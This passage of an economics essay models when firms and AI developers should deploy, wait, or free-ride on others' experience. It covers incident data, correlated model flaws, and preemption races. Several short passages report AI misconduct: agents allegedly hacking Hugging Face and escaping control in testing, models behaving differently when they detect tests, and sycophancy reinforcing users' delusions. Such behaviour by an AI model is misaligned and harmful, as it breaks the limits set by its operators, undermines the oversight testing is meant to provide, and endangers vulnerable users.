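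Incident databases miss the failures that their sources miss. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, and its classification is based on a press article. Without press coverage, such an entry would have nothing to classify. The entry also groups seven lawsuits and four deaths together, so the number of entries doesn't equal the number of harms.

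We also can't tell from a list of cases how common a harm is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. The Human Line Project's 300 cases would then amount to one per 2.3 million weekly users. If only one case in a thousand reached the group, the true rate would be one in 2,300. These rates would call for very different responses, and the list doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

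Bengio and colleagues find the same gap in evidence about scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images made with AI. These harms are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. They describe evidence about AI risks in general as "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a clean result in pre-release testing is weaker evidence than it used to be.

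Sometimes a developer knows of failures that outsiders don't. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's experimental agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but if they are true, an adopter who relied on published incidents had only a small part of the evidence. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) includes OpenAI's response that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it. If that is right, a failure at one developer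 is also evidence of risk at the others.

### When another developer's system fails

The strength of the warning depends on c, the correlation between the flaws of two systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers whose systems are each flawed with probability μ. It assumes a positive correlation because developers use similar methods and often build on a small set of underlying models. The probability that both systems are flawed is then μ² + cμ(1 − μ), and the probability that a given developer's system is flawed while the other's is sound is (1 − c)μ(1 − μ).

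Dividing each by the probability of what one has learned about the other system gives the update rule:

own risk if the other system proves safe = μ(1 − c)

own risk if the other system proves flawed = μ + c(1 − μ).

The two results always differ by c. If μ is 0.3 and c is 0.5, news about the other system changes the estimated risk of one's own to either 0.15 or 0.65. If c is 0.1, the estimate changes to 0.27 or 0.37, which is still close to 0.3.

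The insurance company's figures show how much correlation is needed for waiting to be worthwhile. Suppose other firms are using an agent from a rival supplier, and everyone will know in a year whether it is sound. The company would use its own supplier's agent, which nobody has tried. As before, a sound agent brings 100, a flawed one costs 150, δ is 0.9, and deploying now is worth 25.

| Correlation c | Own risk if the rival's agent is sound | Own risk if it is flawed | Value of waiting a year |
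|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 22.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 25.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 39.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 63 |

The company should deploy whenever its own risk is below 0.4. When c is 0.1, it would deploy even after the rival's agent had failed, so the news has no value and waiting only delays deployment. Waiting becomes worthwhile when c reaches about 0.2.

The company can also test its own agent. A clean result offsets a rival's failure if the test is good enough. If it detects a flaw with probability q and never raises a false alarm, Choi and colleagues show that the company ends up less worried than it was at the start when

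q > c / [μ + c(1 − μ)].

The test has to catch more than 77 percent of flaws when c is 0.5, but only 27 percent when c is 0.1.

### How similar are the errors?

No one has measured c for serious failures in deployment. Researchers have instead compared the mistakes that models make on test questions, where they can collect thousands of errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, it happened 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different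 architectures. This is evidence of shared causes, but it doesn't measure c, because it excludes questions that only one of the two models got wrong.

The closest figures to c come from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which marked each answer right or wrong and correlated the results across 15 models from nine developers. If each question stands for a possible flaw, this correlation plays the same role as c in the update rule. It averaged 0.46 on a mixture of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. It was only slightly higher between models from the same developer, at 0.53 and 0.40. With c between 0.38 and 0.46, waiting to see how the rival's agent performs would be worth about 34 to 37 to the insurance company, well above the 25 from deploying now.

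But averages hide large differences between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models' forecasts on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, with 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this similarity is expected, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. An adopter therefore has to judge how similar two developers' systems are with respect to the flaw it fears, rather than look up a single c for the pair.

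Adding more systems to the comparison helps less than one might expect. Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. Because 17 is a small number, the 95 percent interval is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Still, the result suggests that every current model fails some problems for a common reason, and switching suppliers would not protect against such a flaw. Comparing models two at a time will understate these shared failures.

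### Do flaws survive into the next model?

An adopter considering a new model often has a long record for its predecessor, and flaws can pass from one to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the cause of one such flaw, a harmless habit of mentioning goblins, in unusual detail. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly given high scores to answers that compared things to goblins and other creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training material.

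Staff first measured the increase after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025 and did not find it alarming. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI then found the cause and removed it from training. But it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too, so the company had to add an instruction to its programming agent to suppress it. A more serious flaw could pass to a successor in the same way if the developer found its cause only after the successor's training had begun.

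Broader comparisons suggest that only some failures carry over from one model to another. *CritICL* (2026) finds that smaller and larger models in the same family fail in similar ways, but that failures are much less similar across families. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which uses an automated search for models' weaknesses, reports that newer generations eliminate whole categories of failure while others persist. The cause of failure can also change, as *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) shows for agents that carry out long security tasks. Gemini 2.5 mostly failed before it had observed the state of the system it was working on. Gemini 3.7 usually got past that point and often failed later, so a fix for the older model's problem might do little for the newer one.

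The update rule treats good and bad news about a model symmetrically, which is often wrong when predicting how its successor will behave. Once a developer understands a failure, it can try to remove the cause, so a known failure in the old model may be weak evidence about the new one, unless the new one's training began too early to include a fix. A clean record is also less reassuring than the rule implies, because it covers only what the old model could do. If the old model could only draft changes to customer records and the new one can make them, years of safe drafting provide almost no evidence about the risk of deleting data.

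Failures in later models may also be harder to notice. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines problems reported by users of successive open-source models. As the models and the software around them matured, complaints shifted from crashes to subtly wrong behaviour, which, unlike a crash, may go unnoticed for months. If commercial systems follow the same course, users will notice a smaller share of failures, and an adopter that expects a new model's flaws to surface as quickly as the old one's did will stop waiting too soon.

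### The model or the setting?

Companies that use the same model can face different risks, because each adds its own instructions, data and permissions. The Claude Code failures came from this added layer. Anthropic reports that they didn't affect its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Seven weeks of complaints about Claude Code were therefore almost no evidence against those companies' products. However, Anthropic had tested the instruction to be brief for several weeks without finding a problem, and a broader evaluation later showed that it lowered performance by 3 percent for two models. Any company that writes its own instructions could make the same mistake, and other companies' good results with the model wouldn't reveal it.

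The harm linked to GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern. A model's tendency to agree with users carries over from one use to another, but the damage it does depends on the use. In a long personal conversation, it may reinforce a delusion. An agent that updates insurance records has little opportunity to do that, though it might too readily accept a clerk's mistaken correction.

The insurance company can split its risk along these lines. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the model has a flaw that would affect any adopter, and an independent 12.5 percent chance that something goes wrong in the company's own setting, such as a clash with an old record format. The agent works only if neither happens, so the probability that it works is 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, and μ is still 0.3. If another insurer with the same risks deploys the same model and all goes well, the model is sound and the company's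 risk falls to 0.125. Only a pilot on the company's own records could reduce that risk further.

If the other insurer's deployment fails, the update rule with c = 0.58 gives a two-thirds probability (0.2/0.3) that the model is to blame and raises the company's own risk to 0.71. The company would then give up on the agent, despite a one in three chance that the fault lay entirely in the other insurer's setting. If the other insurer also published the cause, the company would know whether to give up or go ahead at a risk of 0.125. On the company's usual figures, that raises the value of waiting from 43.3 to 49.5.

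## What happens when everyone waits for someone else?

The insurance company does best when another insurer deploys the same agent first. But the other insurer can make the same calculation, and would also prefer to go second. Informational free-riding means holding back to use what others learn at their own expense and risk, and it works only if someone else goes first.

Suppose two insurers each have the company's original figures, and a year of use at either firm is certain to show both whether the agent is sound. If only one deploys, it can expect 25 and the other can expect 63. If both deploy, each can expect 25 and would rather have waited. If both wait, neither learns anything, and they face the same choice a year later.

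There is no problem if everybody knows which firm will go first. That firm accepts 25, because waiting for a rival that won't move would bring it only 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. But often nothing singles out either firm. The equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan, is then for each to deploy at random, with a probability x that leaves the other indifferent between deploying and waiting:

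25 = 63x + 22.5(1 − x).

This makes x about 6 percent a year. On average, more than seven years pass before either firm deploys. Each firm can expect only 25, no more than if it could learn nothing from the other. With ten insurers, each has nine others to rely on, and the average delay before the first deployment grows to almost 14 years.

*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys several models of this kind of waiting. In Mariotti's model, the first adoption reveals a technology's quality to every firm, yet there is some chance that no firm ever adopts it. In Kapur's, one firm's experience is only partial evidence, so each adoption starts a new round of waiting among the remaining firms.

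### How many go ahead?

Two insurers could talk to each other, but Frick and Ishii study a market with so many adopters that no single one noticeably affects what the others learn. All adopters have the same confidence p and discount rate r. As in the earlier single-adopter example, a sound product is worth +1, a flawed one is worth −1, and adoption is final. Opportunities to adopt come up at random times. Only a flawed product can cause a public breakdown, and the first one ends adoption.

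Outsiders still expose a flaw at the yearly rate ε, but now adopters also expose it through their own use. If n adopters go ahead each year and each reveals a flaw at rate a, the total discovery rate is ε + an. Suppose a flaw causes one failure in every 100,000 uses, each adopter's early experience consists of 2,000 uses, and half of all failures become public. Then about one adopter in a hundred would publicly expose the flaw, so a = 0.01.

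Each adopter again weighs the chance of avoiding a flawed product in the next moment against the cost of delay. With the new discovery rate in place of ε, the two sides balance when

(1 − p)(ε + an) = r(2p − 1),

which gives the number of adopters who go ahead each year:

n = r(2p − 1) / [a(1 − p)] − ε/a.

With r = 0.1, p = 0.8 and no outside source of news, n is 0.3/a, or 30 adopters a year at a = 0.01. If more than 30 went ahead, flaws would surface so quickly that each of them would prefer to wait. If fewer did, those waiting would learn too little to justify the delay, and some of them would join.

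Since everyone is indifferent between waiting and adopting at once, both are worth 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A large group that coordinated could do much better. If a small share of its members adopted first, the group would quickly learn whether the product was flawed, and the rest could avoid the loss if it was. The average value would then approach 0.8.

The loss is greater when people are less optimistic. If p is 0.5 or less and there is no outside news, nobody ever adopts or learns anything. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a confidence of 0.4, so none has a reason to go first. If 300 of them did so anyway, they would together lose 60 on average. At a = 0.01, however, their experience would expose a flawed product 95 percent of the time, and the other 9,700 firms could expect to gain about 3,590 in total.

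### Why better reporting may not help

Suppose all failures become public instead of half, which doubles a to 0.02. The number of adopters who go ahead then falls from 30 to 15 a year. Each reveals twice as much, but there are half as many, so the discovery rate is still 0.3. As time passes without a breakdown, the two markets develop as follows.

| Time without a breakdown | Confidence | Yearly discovery rate if flawed | New adopters a year, a = 0.01 | Adopters so far, a = 0.01 | New adopters a year, a = 0.02 | Adopters so far, a = 0.02 |
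|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1.7 years | 0.90 | 0.8 | 80 | 81 | 40 | 41 |
| 2.3 years | 0.95 | 1.8 | 180 | 156 | 90 | 78 |

Once some adopters are free-riding, better sharing of experience slows adoption and leaves the average adopter no better or worse off. Frick and Ishii call this a saturation effect. Slower adoption delays the benefits of a sound product but also exposes fewer people to a flawed one, and in equilibrium the two effects cancel out.

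Better sharing can even slow learning for a time. When only a few adopters remain, they have little to learn from one another, so they stop waiting and adopt at the first opportunity. Better sharing delays the resulting burst of information. Patient adopters lose nothing overall because they learn faster later, but impatient adopters are worse off because they give more weight to the slow early period.

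A drop in adoption can offset the gain from outside testing in the same way. In the example, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 reduces the number of adopters from 30 a year to 20, so the discovery rate stays at 0.3. At this level of confidence, testing speeds up learning only when ε exceeds 0.3, at which point nobody adopts and the testers supply all the information.

Incident reporting can still be useful. Saturation occurs only in markets large enough for free-riding to have begun, and in smaller markets Frick and Ishii find that better sharing makes adopters better off. The product they study also never changes, whereas an AI developer that hears about a failure can often repair it. But reporting rules alone may produce less new evidence than their designers expect, because some organisations will respond by waiting for others' reports.

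The result also changes if adopters affect one another's profits. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2024), in *Slow Social Learning*, give a two-period example in which the chance of learning after the first period whether a product is sound equals the share of the market that has adopted it, multiplied by a measure of how well experience spreads. Suppose the product has a 0.8 probability of being sound, and in each period an adopter gains 1 if it is sound and loses 3 if it is flawed. If the measure rises from 0.5 to 1, the share that adopts early falls from two thirds to one third, and the chance of learning whether the product is sound stays at one third.

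Suppose a sound product brings each adopter up to 0.1 more as others adopt it, as software that exchanges data with other firms' software might. The same improvement in sharing then lowers the chance of learning from 45 to 38 percent, because there are fewer early adopters than before, which makes adopting early even less attractive. If adopters compete, and each earns up to 0.1 less as others adopt, the improvement raises the chance from 26 to 29 percent, because having fewer other early adopters is now an advantage.

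### How long does the waiting last?

Adoption speeds up in the table because confidence grows with every month without bad news, so adopters give up more by waiting. Some will keep waiting only if bad news also becomes more likely to arrive soon, and that takes a growing number of new adopters. Near the end, the few who remain all adopt as soon as they can, and the numbers fall because hardly anyone is left. A graph of total adoption therefore has the S shape that economists have found for many innovations. This shape doesn't prove that anyone was free-riding, because it also appears in models where news of a product spreads like an epidemic or where adopters differ in how much they gain.

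If opportunities to adopt come up all the time and there is no outside news, everyone will have adopted a sound product within

(1/r) × ln[p / (2p − 1)]

years, where p is the starting confidence. With r at 0.1, the limit is 2.9 years at a confidence of 0.8, 5.6 years at 0.7 and 11 years at 0.6. It holds no matter how many adopters there are.

These times are long compared with the life of an AI model, but adopters also lose more by waiting when a model's life is short. An adopter that expects a model to be outdated within a year or so behaves as if r were closer to 1 than to 0.1. At r = 1 and a confidence of 0.8, 300 adopters a year go ahead instead of 30, and the waiting lasts at most three and a half months. Free-riding should therefore be a bigger problem for commitments that outlast any one model, such as reorganising a department around AI agents.

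The formula for n is based on the assumption that adopters produce evidence only when they first adopt. An AI agent in daily use can fail at any time, so it is more realistic to assume that every existing user keeps producing evidence. Frick and Ishii show that much the same formula then gives the total number of users instead of the number of new users each year. In the example, the total would be 30 users at a confidence of 0.8 and 80 at 0.9, almost the same as the 81 in the table.

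### When the news is good

Frick and Ishii's good-news version covers products that attract attention by succeeding. Only a sound product can make news, so silence lowers confidence. Nobody willing to adopt waits to learn from others, so everyone who gets the chance adopts until confidence falls to a certain level. Adoption then stops unless outsiders report a success.

The reason is close to Bernanke's bad news principle. An adopter that is ready to go ahead gains from waiting a moment only if it might hear something that would change its mind. A breakdown would do that, but a success would only confirm its decision. Better sharing of good news therefore speeds up learning without encouraging waiting. When a product can produce both kinds of news, waiting returns only if bad news arrives faster than good. An AI system whose impressive results are widely shared and whose failures rarely become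 public may therefore spread quickly even if it is no safer than others.

Firms can still free-ride on each other's good news when trying a product means accepting an expected loss to learn about it. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Manso and Pourbabaee, 2026) models two firms that can each try a risky method now and again later. Suppose they think the method has a 60 percent chance of being good. A good method is equally likely to earn 1 or lose 0.5, while a bad one always loses 0.5. Trying it now therefore loses each firm 0.05 on average, but a single success proves that the method is good. If the two periods count equally, both firms try it now as long as each has less than a two-thirds chance of seeing the other's result. Above that threshold, only one firm tries it now and the other waits. At the threshold, this switch reduces their combined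 expected gain by a quarter.

### When firms watch one another's choices

The adopters in these models learn from one another's results, whereas the firms in Chamley and Gale's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994) learn from one another's decisions. Each firm has private information about whether an investment is worthwhile and reveals it only by investing.

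Suppose a tool is equally likely to be good or bad. Adopting it costs 0.6, and it is worth 1 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Two firms examine it separately, and each reaches a favourable judgement 70 percent of the time if the tool is good and 30 percent of the time if it is bad. A firm with a favourable judgement expects to gain 0.1 by adopting now. It would like to know the other firm's judgement, because a second favourable one would raise its expected gain to about 0.24 and an unfavourable one would turn it into a loss of 0.1. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a firm with a favourable judgement adopts immediately with probability 0.78 in equilibrium. If neither firm adopts at first, each takes the other's inaction as a bad sign, and neither ever adopts. When both judgements are favourable, this happens about 5 percent of the time.

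Each firm's expected gain is still 0.1, the same as if it couldn't observe the other. Ohio State University's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, shows that in general the losses from delay cancel everything that firms could gain from watching one another. In a large market, very few firms invest at first, and then investment either surges or collapses. If firms are also patient, they almost never make a bad investment, but they may pass up a good one. Chamley and Gale find that once a market reaches a certain size, adding more firms only increases the number that delay.

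An organisation that sees its competitors holding back from an AI system can't tell from their inaction alone whether they tested the system and found problems or are waiting for someone else. Asking them what they found would distinguish the two explanations.

Sometimes outsiders can see a technology's failures but not which firms have adopted it. Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, show that in this case firms choose their starting dates at random. A year without failures might mean that the technology is sound or that nobody has started using it, and firms that started at different times draw different conclusions from it. All the firms would be better off if they could see one another's adoption decisions. Publishing how many organisations use a system, and for what, may therefore help even where better reporting of failures would change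 little.

### When a few firms can change course

With only a few firms, each can influence what the others do next. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies firms that can switch back and forth between an established technology and a new one, and can see one another's choices and breakdowns. Airbus, for instance, went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after suspected lithium-ion battery fires on Boeing's 787.

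Let the established technology cost 1 a year. The new one costs nothing if it is sound, but if it is flawed it breaks down once every ten years on average, at a cost of 20 each time. With r at 0.1, the firms' choices depend on μ:

| Who decides | Uses the new technology fully up to μ = | Uses it at least in part up to μ = |
|---|---|---|
| One firm that ignores the value of learning | 0.50 | 0.50 |
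| One firm that counts the value of learning | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two firms deciding separately | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Two firms deciding together | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Between 0.60 and 0.67, each of the two firms uses the new technology less than it would alone, because it can rely partly on the other's experience. Above 0.67, a single firm would not use the technology, but two firms still try it. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) explains why. If one firm tries the technology and nothing goes wrong, the other becomes more confident and starts experimenting too, which benefits the first firm. This encouragement effect is missing from Frick and Ishii's market, where each adopter is too small to influence anyone and cannot adopt twice.

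Frontier developers resemble Keller and Rady's firms more closely than adopters do. They are few, they watch one another's releases, and they can withdraw a system that runs on their own servers. If one developer's release causes no visible trouble, the others may follow. But the model includes only the losses that firms bear themselves. If a breakdown harms outsiders, a wider range of experiments is not necessarily better.

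None of these models rewards a firm for being early. *Second-mover advantages in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, 2000) adds such a reward for two competing firms, and the later survey by Hoppe, the same economist, also describes the result. The first firm to adopt reveals whether the technology raises profits and, if it does, is the only one to benefit for a while. When success is likely enough, each firm tries to adopt just before the other, which makes the first adoption so early that leading is worth no more than following. When success is less likely, the second firm to adopt does better, so both would rather follow. A small fall in the probability of success can leave both firms better off by ending a wasteful race.

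### Who volunteers?

In Frick and Ishii's market, those who go first are no different from those who wait. Real adopters differ, and some will gain by going first whatever the others do. We can identify them with the earlier rule for unequal stakes, under which an adopter with a possible gain G and a possible loss D should go ahead once the odds that the system is sound reach (D/G)(1 + discovery rate/r).

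At a discovery rate of 0.3 and r = 0.1, an adopter with equal stakes needs odds of 4 to 1, which equals the 0.8 confidence in the example. An adopter that stands to gain twice as much as it could lose needs only 2 to 1, so it adopts at once. Its stakes may differ because it has a greater need, like an insurer that is months behind on its records, or because it has backups that halve the damage. An adopter with equal stakes but a discount rate of 0.2 needs 2.5 to 1, so it doesn't wait either. In *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, Laiho and colleagues also find that in a market where adopters differ, those with the most to gain go first. Adoption is still slower than it should be, because even the most eager adopter ignores the value of its experience to everyone else.

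A few volunteers may not speed up learning. If 20 come forward each year at a = 0.01, the number of reluctant adopters who go ahead falls from 30 to 10, and the discovery rate stays at 0.3. Learning speeds up only if there are more than 30 volunteers a year, in which case the others all wait.

The experience of firms that volunteer to deploy first may also be a poor guide for other firms. A firm with excellent backups can restore its records after a failure and never mention it, so the firms that can most safely go first may add the least to public knowledge.

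A seller has its own reason to recruit early users, since their good experiences help sell the product to others. Laiho and Salmi, in *Coasian dynamics and endogenous learning*, study a monopolist that sets prices while buyers learn from earlier buyers' reviews. In their model, sales are still too few and too slow, although the seller can reduce the problem if it can commit in advance. Buyers who expect a discount next year have a second reason to wait, so a promise not to cut the price later could persuade some of them to buy sooner.

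## When does the fear of coming second outweigh the value of waiting?

Waiting is riskier for a frontier developer that expects a first-mover advantage, where the first release wins customers or data that later releases can't win back. A rival could gain that advantage while the developer is still testing.

### How a rival destroys the option to wait

Suppose two developers have built similar systems, and a year of testing would remove the flaws in each. Launching today has an expected loss of 60 from those flaws, and each month of testing reduces that loss by 5. If one developer launches first, it earns 70 minus the expected loss from any remaining flaws, while the other completes its year of tests and earns 30. If both launch together after the full year, each earns 50.

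If one developer plans to launch in month 12, the other can launch in month 11, lose 5 to remaining flaws and still make 65. The developer that planned on month 12 would then do better to launch in month 10 and make 60 than to come second and make 30. Each can gain by launching before the other until month 4, when launching first brings 70 − 40 = 30, the same as coming second. One developer therefore launches eight months too early, and both earn 30 instead of 50.

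Economists call acting early to keep a rival from going first preemption. Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985) showed that when two firms compete, the threat of preemption can leave the first adopter no better off than the second. In their model, delay is worthwhile because the cost of adopting a technology falls over time. Hoppe contrasts this with an earlier model by Reinganum, in which the firms commit to adoption dates at the outset and the first adopter keeps its larger profit. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the first adopter loses that advantage because neither firm can commit to waiting.

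Fudenberg and Tirole find that both firms can wait for the date that suits them best if the gain from moving first is small enough. In the example, if the developers reconsider once a month, both can wait the full year as long as the first launch earns less than 55, because launching a month early would then bring less than the 50 from launching together.

In other models, firms either race or wait, depending on what the second firm gains. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (also covered in Hoppe's survey) study firms whose product improves the longer they delay its launch. The firms race to be first if the improvement costs nothing, but both hold back if it requires enough research spending, because the second firm then does better. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) finds that a cost advantage for the second firm significantly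 delays entry.

There is some evidence of preemption in practice. Genesove studied American newspapers' adoption of offset printing presses between 1964 and 1967 and, according to Hoppe, found that a newspaper whose only competitor had closed was less likely to adopt the new press than one that still had a competitor. This is consistent with papers adopting partly to get ahead of each other, but the surviving paper may also have had less to gain from adopting in a town that had lost a newspaper.

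### A race that both developers lose

Choi and colleagues, whose rule for correlated flaws appeared earlier, model preemption and learning together. Each of two developers can deploy in the first period, or test first and decide in the second whether to deploy. A sound system earns its developer 1 in each period that the developer has the whole market. A flawed system costs its developer L in liability. The developer then withdraws it and the harm stops, so deployment is reversible. Testing detects an existing flaw with probability q and never raises a false alarm.

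If both developers deploy at the same time, they split the market, and each takes half the profit or liability it would have had alone. If only one deploys early and its system proves sound, it keeps a share k of the market after the other enters, so the first-mover advantage is k − ½.

Let μ be 0.3, L be 3 and δ be 1, and suppose that testing is perfect. A developer with no rival would wait. If it deployed early, it would lose 0.2 on average in the first period (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3) and earn 0.7 in the second, for a total of 0.5. If it tested first and deployed only a sound system, it would earn 0.7, so the option value of waiting is 0.2.

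Now add a rival, with a correlation c of 0.5 between the two systems' flaws. The probability that both are sound is 0.595, and the probability that only a given developer's system is sound is 0.105. If both wait, each can expect half of the market in the first case and all of it in the second, or 0.595/2 + 0.105 = 0.40. If both deploy early, they earn the same in the second period but first lose 0.1 each, which leaves 0.30. The other payoffs depend on k:

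| First mover's share k | Both wait | Deploy early alone | Wait while the rival deploys | Both deploy early | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Both wait |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.30 | Both wait or both deploy |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.30 | Both deploy |

When k is 0.9, a developer earns more by deploying early whatever its rival does (0.44 against 0.40 if the rival waits, and 0.30 against 0.16 if it deploys). Both therefore deploy early and earn 0.30, although each would have earned 0.40 if both had waited, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. When k is 0.8, each developer waits if it expects the other to wait and deploys if it expects the other to deploy, so a race can start only because each fears that the other is about to deploy.

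With perfect testing, the result depends on how the first-period loss compares with the expected gain from being first, which is

δ × (probability that both systems are sound) × (k − ½).

If this exceeds 0.2, the whole first-period loss, both developers deploy early. If it lies between 0.1 and 0.2, they may both deploy early or both wait, because a developer that deploys alongside its rival bears only half the loss. Here it reaches 0.1 at a k of about 0.67 and 0.2 at about 0.84.

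The share k is easier to judge in terms of customer loyalty. Suppose a fraction s of the first developer's customers will stay with it whatever its rival offers, and the two developers split the rest evenly. Then k = (1 + s)/2. A race becomes possible when s reaches about one third and certain when s reaches about two thirds.

More similar systems make the race more likely, because a developer has to share the market only if both systems are sound, and that happens more often when their flaws are correlated. At a k of 0.8, raising c from 0.5 to anything above 0.84 makes early deployment certain. A developer with a perfect test has nothing to learn from its rival, so similarity gives it no added reason to wait, even though a rival's experience reveals more about one's own system when the two are similar. More generally, Choi and colleagues find that when a developer's own test is informative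 enough for it to ignore its rival's results, it becomes more eager to deploy early if the rival does.

Deploying early is a mistake for the two developers only if testing would have worked well. If tests found 80 percent of flaws instead of all of them, each developer would get about 0.26 by waiting, less than the 0.30 from deploying early. Waiting is better only if tests find more than about 87 percent of flaws. Below that, the developers do better to deploy and learn from use, since they can stop after the first period, at least if they count only their own profits and liabilities.

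The race also depends on the assumption that a developer with half the market bears half the liability. Suppose instead that a flawed system costs its maker the full 3, however few customers it has. At a k of 0.9, one developer would still gain by deploying early alone. But the other would lose about 0.15 by deploying early too and could make 0.16 by waiting, so only one would deploy early. Splitting the liability makes sense for compensation paid to each customer, but not for a fine or a loss of reputation that doesn't depend on market share.

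### When both wait too long

The same model can produce the opposite failure. Let both systems have exactly the same flaws (c = 1), so that deploying one reveals everything about the other. Raise μ to 0.35, set k at 0.6, and suppose that tests find only 65 percent of flaws. Each developer can then expect:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Deploy early | −0.01 | 0.125 |

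Waiting is better whatever the rival does, so both wait and earn about 0.02 each, although each would earn 0.125 if both deployed early. This is informational free-riding. Each would like the other to find out whether the shared design is sound, and a k of 0.6 is too small a reward for going first.

Waiting is worth so little here because the developers test separately and keep the results private. If the design is flawed, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of them will miss the flaw and deploy. If they shared their results, they would deploy a flawed design only when both tests missed the flaw, a chance of about 12 percent. Each could then expect 0.26 from waiting, about twice what early deployment would bring. In this example, the developers would therefore gain more from sharing test results than from deploying sooner.

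The 12 percent figure assumes that the tests miss flaws independently. If both tests missed exactly the same flaws, sharing results would add nothing. But a flaw would then reach the market only 35 percent of the time, and waiting would be worth 0.14 to each developer, still more than deploying early. The excessive waiting in this example occurs because the flaw is shared but the tests are separate and often disagree about it.

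"Too long" here means too long to maximize the developers' combined profits. Waiting may still be better for society if a flawed system harms people whom the developers don't have to compensate. Suppose customers gain nothing beyond what they pay for, and a flaw in a system that serves the whole market does total damage D, of which the developers pay 3. Once D exceeds about 4.4, society is better off if both developers wait, even though they would earn more if both deployed early. Choi and colleagues show more generally that when the two periods count equally and the damage is large enough, early deployment is bad for society, so a race to the bottom harms everyone else as well as the developers.

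### From racing to waiting as risk rises

Choi and colleagues map the general case with both L and δ set at 1. They look at values of μ above one half, because below that level deployment pays for itself in the first period and the developers do best by both deploying at once. As the risk rises, the market passes through three regimes:

| Regime | Where it occurs | With k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | k above μ/(2 − 2μ) | μ from 0.50 to 0.60 |
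| Too little early deployment | k below μ/(2 − 2μ), with μ below 0.73 | μ from 0.60 to 0.73 |
| No distortion | μ above 0.73 | μ above 0.73 |

At moderate risk, a developer will accept a first-period loss to win market share. As the risk grows, that loss becomes too large, and the developer prefers to let its rival experiment. When the risk exceeds 0.73, the developers would wait even if they decided together.

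Each regime shows which failure can happen, but it covers many combinations of test quality and correlation, and in some of them the developers choose well. The map also assumes that when two outcomes are possible, the developers end up in the one that is better for both. Without that assumption, races driven by the fear of missing out occur over a much wider range.

The 50 percent risk threshold, which may sound too high for any real product, comes from setting L at 1. When L is 3, as in the worked examples, deployment stops paying for itself in the first period once μ exceeds 25 percent. The threshold depends on how the expected liability compares with the profit from a sound system.

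### Do pioneers keep their lead?

Choi and colleagues assume a value for k instead of estimating one. Business researchers have spent decades trying to measure how much pioneers gain, and for much of that time the advantage looked large. In the widely used PIMS database, businesses that called themselves pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, compared with 12 to 15 percent for late entrants.

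Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) gives reasons why entering a market first could help or hurt a firm. A pioneer may gain a technological lead, secure scarce resources or win loyal customers. But later entrants can free-ride on its investments and enter once uncertainty about the technology and the market has been resolved. They may also benefit when the technology changes or the pioneer is slow to adapt.

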